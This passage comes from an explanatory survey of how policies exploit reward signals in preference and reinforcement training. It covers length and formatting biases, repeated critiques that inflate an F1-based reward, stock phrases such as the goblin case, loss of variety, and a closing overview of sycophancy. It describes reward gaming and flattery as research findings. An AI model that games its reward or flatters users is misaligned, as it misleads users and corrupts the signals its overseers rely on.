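GRPO gives each answer one advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. The standard version then divides each answer's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Each token receives −0.002 if the answer has 500 tokens and −0.0002 if it has 5,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces short ones more per token.

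The policy gets no additional reward for the extra text, and a long wrong answer still gets no reward, so this growth isn't gaming in the sense used here.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division by length from GRPO and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Answers grew under both the standard and modified versions while the reward was rising. Under standard GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. The modified version largely prevented this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter. It also dropped another scaling term, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of dividing by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds evidence from a fine-tuning method with the same scaling by length, which produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than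 when trained on correct ones alone.

Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that it is minor in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to each update. That balance may well keep average length stable, but wrong answers can still grow while correct ones shrink. A small measurement in *R²PO* (2026) is consistent with this: after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to GSM8K problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. However, it covers only 100 problems, and wrong answers were longer even before training, presumably because hard problems take more work.

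Liu, Yin and colleagues show more clearly that the loss affects answer length. They trained the same vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that computes its updates over whole answers instead of single tokens, and kept everything else the same. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They attribute this to GSPO's clipping rule, which discards more wrong answers than correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. The choice of problems also affected length under GSPO, where answers shortened on one dataset but lengthened when the researchers added harder mathematics problems, which need longer reasoning.

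Answer length affects the update whether the loss is averaged within each answer or over all tokens. Suppose a group contains a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 4,000. Averaging within each answer gives the two answers equal weight, but each token of the wrong answer counts a quarter as much as a token of the correct one. Averaging over all tokens weights every token equally, so the wrong answer supplies 80% of them and dominates the update. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compared the two rules on mathematics problems and found that neither was consistently better. On one dataset, averaging over all tokens gave a 7-billion-parameter model higher peak accuracy (35.4% against 34.1%) but a smaller model lower final accuracy (43.5% against 46.1%). Their own rule averages over tokens separately for correct and incorrect answers, then weights the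 two averages by the numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

A length penalty can also affect correct and wrong answers differently. In a training run described in *Residual Advantage* (2026), the reward penalised length only when the answer was correct, so nothing in it discouraged wrong answers from growing longer. Correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones rose to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. This was a single run, and the wrong answers may have been longer partly because the problems were harder.

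The averaging problem also occurs in preference training. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula doesn't. One of them was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used. This division may therefore have contributed to the growth in answer length they measured, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Answers did not get longer when they trained with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores fell slightly with length, and got shorter when they used the balanced Stack reward model.

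When developers combine a learned reward with GRPO, both the reward and the loss may lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), this combination doubled the length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward that takes length into account, the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, so the large improvement didn't depend on longer answers. The result doesn't settle whether the learned reward or the loss had added the extra tokens, because a reward that discourages length can offset the effect of either.

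## Lists, bold text and other formatting

Like extra length, formatting can help the reader or only make an answer look better. Numbered steps help someone resetting a router keep their place when they look away from the screen, and a table helps someone choose between three phones. Lists work less well for an argument because they tend to leave out the words, such as "because" and "although", that connect one claim to the next.

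A policy can add formatting without knowing more about the subject, so a wrong answer is as easy to format as a right one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example about why leaves change colour in autumn. A short plain answer correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments show through. A longer answer with bold phrases refers to a made-up "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scores the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a 50.4% chance of preferring the false answer, so the reward model effectively fails to distinguish them. When the researchers suppressed the neurons most correlated with length, bold text and three other surface features, the correct answer scored higher.

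### When only the format differs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". For each pattern except length, they built 200 matched pairs, each made up of an answer containing the pattern and the same answer with it removed. A judge that ignores the pattern should choose the version containing it about half the time, with a tie counting as half a win.

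| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| FsfairX 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

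All five models favour bold text, but emojis would earn reward from Skywork-Critic and lose it with FsfairX. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

These win rates show how consistently a judge prefers the format, not how much it matters. ArmoRM's 98% could come from a tiny bonus that any real difference in content would outweigh. GPT-4 Turbo could also declare ties, and it did so on 53% of the list pairs. It chose the list on 44.5% and the plain version on 2.5%. (These figures imply a win rate of 71%, a little below the one in the table.)

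The bonus for formatting was sometimes large enough to change which of two different answers GPT-4 preferred. In one example, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers reached 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation until Zhang and colleagues added bold text to the other. This is one of two examples they give, and they don't report how often such reversals happen.

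### How far people share the preference

Zhang and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 preferences by counting how often certain patterns appeared in preferred and rejected answers. In about 50,000 human votes from Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%. In about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, bold text appeared in 42.8% of preferred answers and 16.8% of rejected ones, and lists appeared in 61.7% and 50.0%. They conclude that GPT-4 generally favors the same patterns as people but more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favors emojis and links.

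The counts support this conclusion best for bold text. The gap for exclamation marks is larger in the human votes, and emojis and links are slightly more common in the answers people preferred. The two sets of judgements also cover different answers. The AlpacaEval answers come from 258 models. If the stronger models use more bold text, winning answers will contain more of it even if the judge ignores formatting.

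A controlled test found much closer agreement between people and reward models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to add structure, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that no pair compared a rewritten answer with an original. Four reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time on average, about as often as people preferred it. The models' preferences differed from the majority of three human raters on only about 13% of pairs.

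*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a much weaker human preference. Two annotators compared 30 pairs, each with the same content in Markdown (the markup that chatbots use for bold text and lists) and in plain prose. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B chose it 73–97% of the time. This sample is too small to overturn the larger study. The tests also differ, because an instruction to make an answer "more structured" can improve its organisation as well as its markup.

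In ordinary use, formatting seems to sway people only slightly. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena, with a regression like Arena's style control. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, and the same difference in lists with 6.6%. After the researchers also accounted for length and language, the figure for bold text fell to 11%, which would turn an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. The figure for lists fell to 1.7% and was no longer statistically significant. Like Arena's figures, these are associations, and some of the remaining effect of bold text may be deserved. When the researchers compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, adjusting for presentation didn't clearly make them better measures of capability.

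### Jargon and vagueness

Jargon can make an answer look expert, and a long series of broad claims can make it look comprehensive. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They tested both features with the same double rewriting.

People chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. On average, the reward models favored neither version by much, so a policy would gain or lose little reward by adding jargon, even though people dislike it.

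One possible cause is the Skywork preference data, on which developers had trained all four reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from this data and found that when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Jargon often accompanies expertise or a technical question in natural answers, but in a matched pair it mostly makes the same content harder to read. Training only on natural answers gives a reward model little signal for telling these cases apart.

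The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less because such claims are hard to prove wrong.

The vagueness result is less reliable than the jargon result. Most of the questions were about language processing research, so the researchers judged the answers themselves instead of hiring raters, knowing what they were testing. In their published example, the specific answer is prose, while the vague one is a list of labelled topics such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". Some of the apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for lists.

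Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the answer with the added flaw always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, where the models had already matched people, but a change that small could be chance.

### From biased data to a formatted policy

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores answers for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They removed pairs containing the patterns under study, then added matched pairs in which the formatted answer was always preferred. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each mixture.

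| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Adding roughly 500 pairs, 0.7% of the data, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The two answers in each added pair differed only in format, which made the pattern easy to learn. The researchers had also removed the examples in which a formatted answer lost, so nothing in the data contradicted the pattern. The same 500 pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset.

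However, ordinary data can produce a strong bias on its own. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model in the same way but left the formatted answers in, it favored answers with bold text 89% of the time and answers with lists 92.5%. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, 34.5% of preferred answers contain lists, compared with 27.9% of rejected ones. As with length, a modest imbalance in the data became a very consistent preference in the reward model.

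Deleting formatted examples didn't reliably solve the problem. The reward model in the first row of the table still chose bold text 57.5% of the time, which with 200 pairs is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected with no preference. Another run with deletion produced an almost neutral model, which chose bold text 49% of the time and lists 52.5%. But deletion removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell in all four categories of RewardBench, including from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety.

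Deletion also failed to stop the policy from using more formatting. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used many lists and bold phrases, and DPO training on the first-row reward model's choices made both more common. One likely reason is that the reward model still favoured long or well-organised answers, which usually contain lists when this policy writes them. A reward model trained without formatted answers also has no examples from which to learn that formatting is irrelevant.

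Zhang and colleagues got better results with a direct penalty. They gave the reward model a second output to absorb the effect of formatting, and penalised any correlation between the main score and the number of bold phrases or list items. The preference for bold text fell to 50.5% and the preference for lists to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

One experiment tested how a policy exploits the bias. It started with a policy that rarely used bold text and trained it using a reward model that had been trained on both kinds of biased pairs. Offline DPO used a single batch of answers from the starting policy, while iterative DPO collected new answers from the current policy in each of three rounds.

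| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | GSM8K mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The methods that kept sampling from the current policy increased bold text far more, because each round produced more bold text to reward. Iterative DPO also updated its base policy after each round, so its KL penalty never measured the total distance from the original policy.

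AlpacaEval win rates doubled or tripled, while mathematics scores rose or fell by less than four points. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may be real, since a model can improve at conversation without improving at mathematics. But some may come from formatting, because the length correction doesn't adjust for it and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gives higher scores to responses with bold text.

The experiment has no control policy trained online with an unbiased reward model, so it can't show how much the added pairs contributed. They clearly weren't necessary for a large increase in bold text. An earlier RLHFlow model started from the same policy and was trained with iterative DPO using a reward model that nobody had deliberately biased, and 41.5% of its answers contained bold text.

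Best-of-N changed formatting much less, probably because the candidates also differed in other ways. When the reward model was biased towards both bold text and lists, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 256 raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Newer reward models and judges

*RM-Bench* tests whether formatting outweighs correctness, which matched pairs can't show. It presents each right and wrong answer in three styles: short and plain, detailed and plain, and detailed with Markdown (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026). Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, and Shinoda and colleagues tested the other three models below. The figures show how often each model scored the right answer above the wrong one.

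| Reward model | Right answer has the more elaborate style | Same style | Wrong answer has the more elaborate style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM 2B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. Even the 70-billion-parameter model barely beats that when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

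These figures combine the effects of length and formatting, because the elaborate styles are also more detailed. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that formatting matters separately. The researchers compared answers that were identical except for their Markdown markup to find which internal features of a reward model respond to the markup. Switching off ten of these features raised accuracy in the hardest condition by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers, where language models tend to process the surface of a text.

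Newer training data helps, but a good benchmark score can hide a remaining bias. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models that scored 45–60% in the same condition. They also collected 1,000 Arena pairs in which the voter had preferred a shorter answer with no more Markdown than its rival. The reward models agreed with the voters on only 20–51% of these pairs. The best of the five on *RM-Bench* came from Skywork's heavily curated second generation, but it agreed with the voters only 23% of the time. The test is deliberately harsh because it includes only votes that went against the usual preference. Some of those votes were probably careless, so even a reward model that had learned average taste perfectly would do badly.

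Recent AI judges resist formatting much better when they can check the answer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave wrong solutions to mathematics problems professional formatting, with typeset equations and step headings, and left the correct solutions plain. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 91.2%. Soumik's judges were older models, but the two results are compatible, because a judge can favour Markdown when the content is the same and still reject a well-formatted mistake. A policy could therefore still gain reward through formatting on open-ended prompts, where its answers are often close in quality and the judge has no calculation to check.

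### Format rewards checked by a program

A related failure can occur when a program checks the answers. The program has to find each answer first, so developers often add a small reward for putting the answer in a set place, such as between two tags. If the policy can't yet solve any of its training problems, every answer in a GRPO group earns zero for accuracy, and the accuracy reward produces no update. The format reward still produces updates, because some answers use the tags and others don't. Training can continue until every answer has the tags, with the format reward at its maximum and accuracy still at zero.

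This case is simpler than a learned preference for bullet points because the developer wrote the rule and knows what earns the reward. Recording the two rewards separately makes the failure obvious, without matched pairs or human raters. The fixes are also more direct because the developer has a separate measure of correctness, which is usually missing with a learned reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends making the reward depend on correctness when a policy exploits one part of it. In this example, the policy would then earn no reward at all, so the developer would also need to give partial credit, Verma's remedy for a reward stuck at zero.

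## Repetition, stock phrases and verbal habits

A policy can repeat a word or an argument within one answer, use the same phrase in answers to unrelated prompts, or give nearly the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. Readers can easily see repetition within an answer, but finding an overused phrase requires counting words across thousands of answers, and finding a loss of variety requires sampling the same prompt repeatedly. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so its score can fall when an answer repeats itself but can't depend on how many other answers contain the same phrase.

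### Repetition within an answer

In a lecture on over-optimisation, Lambert illustrates early chat models with a reply that repeats the word "Javascript" over and over. Other models apologised constantly or kept reminding the user that they were AI language models.

Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a policy they had deliberately over-optimised. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", that this was "negatively effecting" the lease, and "pls halp". Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics was much the same and also used the phrase "stubbornly postponees". Eight of the published examples contain three question marks followed by "negatively effecting". So the policy repeated itself more across posts than within any one summary.

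Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still give the rough gist of the post, which may help explain their high scores. The template includes a person, a conflict, its consequences and a plea for help, as good summaries of advice posts often do. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't test which parts earned the reward.

A reward model can score such text highly and still be accurate on ordinary summaries. The researchers' later 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. But its training comparisons came from a fairly narrow range of summaries. If mentioning the request for help once improves a summary, and no summary in the data mentions it twenty times, the reward model has no examples showing that the other nineteen mentions add nothing.

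The KL penalty restrains this kind of text by reducing the reward for words that are unlikely under the base policy. The over-optimised summaries came from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats, whereas best-of-N sampling with 60,000 candidates reaches only about 10. Over a summary of 50 tokens, 250 nats is 5 per token, so a typical token was about 150 times more likely than under the base policy. With β = 0.05, the penalty would be 12.5 points. This policy would receive more reward than the base policy after the penalty only if its summaries scored more than 12.5 points higher on average.

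The penalty works less well against loops, because language models tend to continue a repetition once it has started. Suppose the base policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to repeat a word, but a 90% chance of continuing at each later step. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points for starting the loop and only about 0.01 for each further repetition. If the reward model adds 0.02 points per repetition, the added reward exceeds the total penalty after about 70 repetitions. However, a program can easily detect such a loop and penalise it directly.

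### A reward for repeated critiques

Repetition is harder to detect when the reward comes from comparing points of argument. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. During training, the reward model is itself a policy, rewarded for choosing the answer that people preferred.

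A model that has only two options can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave flawed critiques in 26% and 34%, respectively, of the cases where they chose correctly. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human critique, as judged by GPT-5-mini.

At first, this reward measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critique covered. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, because each one was another chance to match the human's points. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

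The researchers switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own points that match. This should have discouraged padding with irrelevant criticisms. But late in a longer training run, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its answers became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell.

Repetition could have raised the F1 score by increasing precision. Suppose the human makes two points, and the model makes one matching point and three irrelevant ones. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4 and the F1 score is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the extra reward. If the model writes the matching point four times and the comparison counts every copy, precision rises to 4/7 and the F1 score to 0.53, which earns the extra reward.

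Wang and colleagues responded by telling the model making the comparison to check first for repeated arguments. This closes that loophole, but a policy could still reword the same point each time, and a check for identical arguments might miss the repetition.

Critiques also became repetitive when the reward did not depend on their content. The model trained only on correct choices used 1,633 different verbs and adjectives in its critiques of a test set, compared with 4,436 for the model also trained on human critiques. The first model relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". This could happen without the stock wording earning any reward, because nothing in the reward favoured a more specific critique.

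### Words that raters slightly prefer

Readers noticed that chatbots overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback could be the cause. They compared the base version of a small Llama model with the Instruct version, which had gone through preference training. Both versions were given the first half of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts and continued each one from there. The abstracts were from 2020, before chatbots were widespread.

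The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct model's. "Nuanced" rose by a larger factor, from 0.6 to 51.4, but the 0.6 is based on only one or two occurrences.

Juzek and Ward then had the Instruct model write many abstracts from the same keywords and picked 30 pairs of abstracts similar in length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited raters mostly from Africa, because technology companies often hire workers there to provide preference data. Across 4,039 ratings, raters chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

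Even a preference this weak can matter once training amplifies it, but it doesn't obviously explain the size of the change. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 points. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the preferred kind of abstract by 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. The gap is also between whole abstracts that differ in several such words, so the effect of any one word is probably smaller. Several rounds of training could compound the preference, or a reward model could exaggerate it, as reward models did with bold text and lists. The Instruct model also went through supervised fine-tuning, which Juzek and Ward consider an unlikely cause but did not rule out.

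Some verbal habits come from example answers. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The paper also reports that each model has its own favourite names, such as "Elara" in Gemma's stories.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a reward creating a verbal habit. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

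Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in conversations that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could select. Its instructions were to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The instructions probably account for part of that gap, since a model instructed to be whimsical will be somewhat whimsical even without special training.

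To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words on the same training tasks. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The company then tracked how often the two words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only to Nerdy answers. For example, if mentions doubled from 4% to 8% of Nerdy answers, they might double from 0.05% to 0.1% of other answers. One plausible reason is that the same parameters produce answers under every personality.

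The habit also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a later model can learn a phrase that an earlier one overuses. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The search also found mentions of frogs, though most were legitimate uses of the word.

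OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures such as goblins and gremlins, and filtered these mentions from the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions.

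Restricting a reward to certain prompts doesn't confine its effects to those prompts. A developer who adds a reward for one personality needs to measure its effects on the others too, and to check any answers that will become training data. If the habit gets into that data, it may persist even after the developer removes the reward.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish why the reward favoured goblins in particular. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus. The compared answers were for the same task but could differ in other ways, so creature words may have just occurred in the more playful answers. Replacing "goblin" with an equally whimsical word would test this, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also doesn't explain how the reward worked, or how much of GPT-5.5's increase came from the fine-tuning data rather than reinforcement learning.

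Mentioning a goblin in a Nerdy answer would be gaming the reward if it raised the score without making the answer more playful. In other answers, the goblins were a side effect, because the Nerdy reward didn't apply there. A developer who used matched pairs to test the rewards for ordinary answers might find no preference for goblins and still have a policy that mentions them too often.

### Loss of variety

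Mode collapse is researchers' term for a model concentrating on a few of the answers it could give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme form. When asked to choose at random among equally likely options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the most likely option's log-probability was more than 14 nats above the alternative's, giving it odds of over a million to one. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes output more random, doesn't help much, because even at a temperature of 2 the odds would be about 1,100 to one.

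The models can describe the right distribution when asked, so they haven't lost the information. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), which reviews this work, the collapse worsens at every stage of post-training.

Preference training seems to account for much of the narrowing. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses, a measure of their unpredictability, fell continuously during RLHF. The literature review in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on preferences consistently reduces variety compared with supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety but DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a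 test built around common misconceptions, produced answers that all meant the same thing, though that can be an improvement for factual questions.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found across several models that supervised fine-tuning also narrows outputs. They attribute this to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting earlier knowledge. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every stage. Two versions went through the same sequence of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on different data and ended up with different amounts of variety, so the training method alone doesn't determine how much variety is lost.

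### Why a reward favours the usual answer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. Analytics Vidhya, a data science website, reports that they examined nearly 7,000 pairs of answers and found that raters chose the more typical one about 17–19% more often, even when both were equally correct. It gives their model of the learned reward as

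r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y|x)

where r_true is the reward without the bias, π₀(y|x) is the answer's probability under the base policy, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the best policy raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, with base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α = 0.2:

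| | Most typical answer | Second answer | Least typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 0.2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| β = 0.05 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation, because the bias is in the preferences, and the formula bears this out. A collapse doesn't require typicality bias, though. *Sample What You Say* notes that preference learning also merges the tastes of different raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one joke and 40% another, and the base policy tells them equally often. The reward gap is then 0.41, and with β = 0.1 the trained policy tells the majority's favourite 98% of the time.

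Random errors in the reward model would also narrow the policy. If the model scores one of two equally good answers 0.3 points higher, that answer's probability relative to the other rises about 400-fold at β = 0.05. Unlike typicality bias, which should favour the answers the base policy already gives most often, random errors should sometimes favour an unusual one. The evidence on raters supports typicality bias as a cause, but it doesn't establish how much of the total narrowing the bias explains.

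### Whether lost variety is gaming

A model whose answers become less varied isn't gaming its reward if each answer is at least as good as before. A person who asks for one name for a cat loses nothing when everyone else gets the same suggestion. Lack of variety does harm when someone asks for twenty names, uses a model to simulate a survey, or works alongside others who use the same model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that groups who develop ideas with language models come up with more similar ones. A reward for single answers doesn't account for this loss, so even a reward model that judged every answer perfectly wouldn't prevent it.

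A policy is gaming the reward when it earns extra reward for familiar wording that doesn't improve the answer. If raters choose the more typical of two equally correct answers, some may do so because they find it clearer, in which case the reward is partly deserved. In a story or a joke, though, familiarity is more often a fault, and a rater who sees each story only once can't tell that the policy has given many other heroes the same name.

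Policies seem able to score well without narrowing their outputs so much. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a reward that encourages a policy to explore different choices of words. Outputs became more varied in wording and meaning, while their quality stayed comparable to that of standard RLHF. Zhang and colleagues recover variety by changing only the prompt, which asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. This suggests that preference training makes unusual answers rare but doesn't erase them.

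### Wording typical of particular models

A reward model can also favour text that sounds like a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this with ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each answer, they calculated how probable its text was under one of these models, adjusted for length, and subtracted the median for the other nine. Plain, common wording is probable under all ten, so subtracting the median shows how much better the answer fits one model's way of writing than the others'.

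They then compared this measure with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 answers. The correlation was weak on average, with a strength of 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model. For individual language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so a reward model may favour one model's style and penalise another's. Squaring those figures suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4–16% for the most affected models.

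The correlations remained after several changes to the calculation, but they don't show that wording raised the reward. The answers also differed in content, and a style associated with better answers would correlate with reward even if style had no effect on the reward model's scores. Differences between prompts could also produce a correlation if one language model is especially good at predicting code and the reward model tends to score coding answers highly. Scoring matched pairs of answers, with the same content written in two models' styles, would give clearer evidence.

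If the effect is real, it matters most when a developer pairs a policy with a reward model that gives higher scores to the policy's existing style. Fein and colleagues warn that such a policy could receive inflated scores regardless of the quality of its answers. Training would favour the answers most typical of its style, which would strengthen its existing verbal habits.

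## Agreement and flattery

Researchers use the word sycophancy for at least four behaviours:

- Agreeing with a false claim. A user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does, and the model says yes.
- Giving up a right answer under challenge. The model correctly names China as the largest rice producer in 2020. The user asks if it is sure, and it apologises and switches to India.
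- Endorsing the user's conduct. A user describes reading a partner's private messages, and the model calls this understandable without mentioning the partner's side.
- Praising the user too much. A weak poem gets warmer comments once the user says they wrote it.

Excessive support for a person's feelings, conduct or self-image is often called social sycophancy. It is harder to measure than agreement with false claims, because there is no answer key for something like the quality of a poem. Most of the figures below concern factual questions. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and note that researchers haven't checked any of them against what people perceive as sycophantic.

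### Before and after preference training

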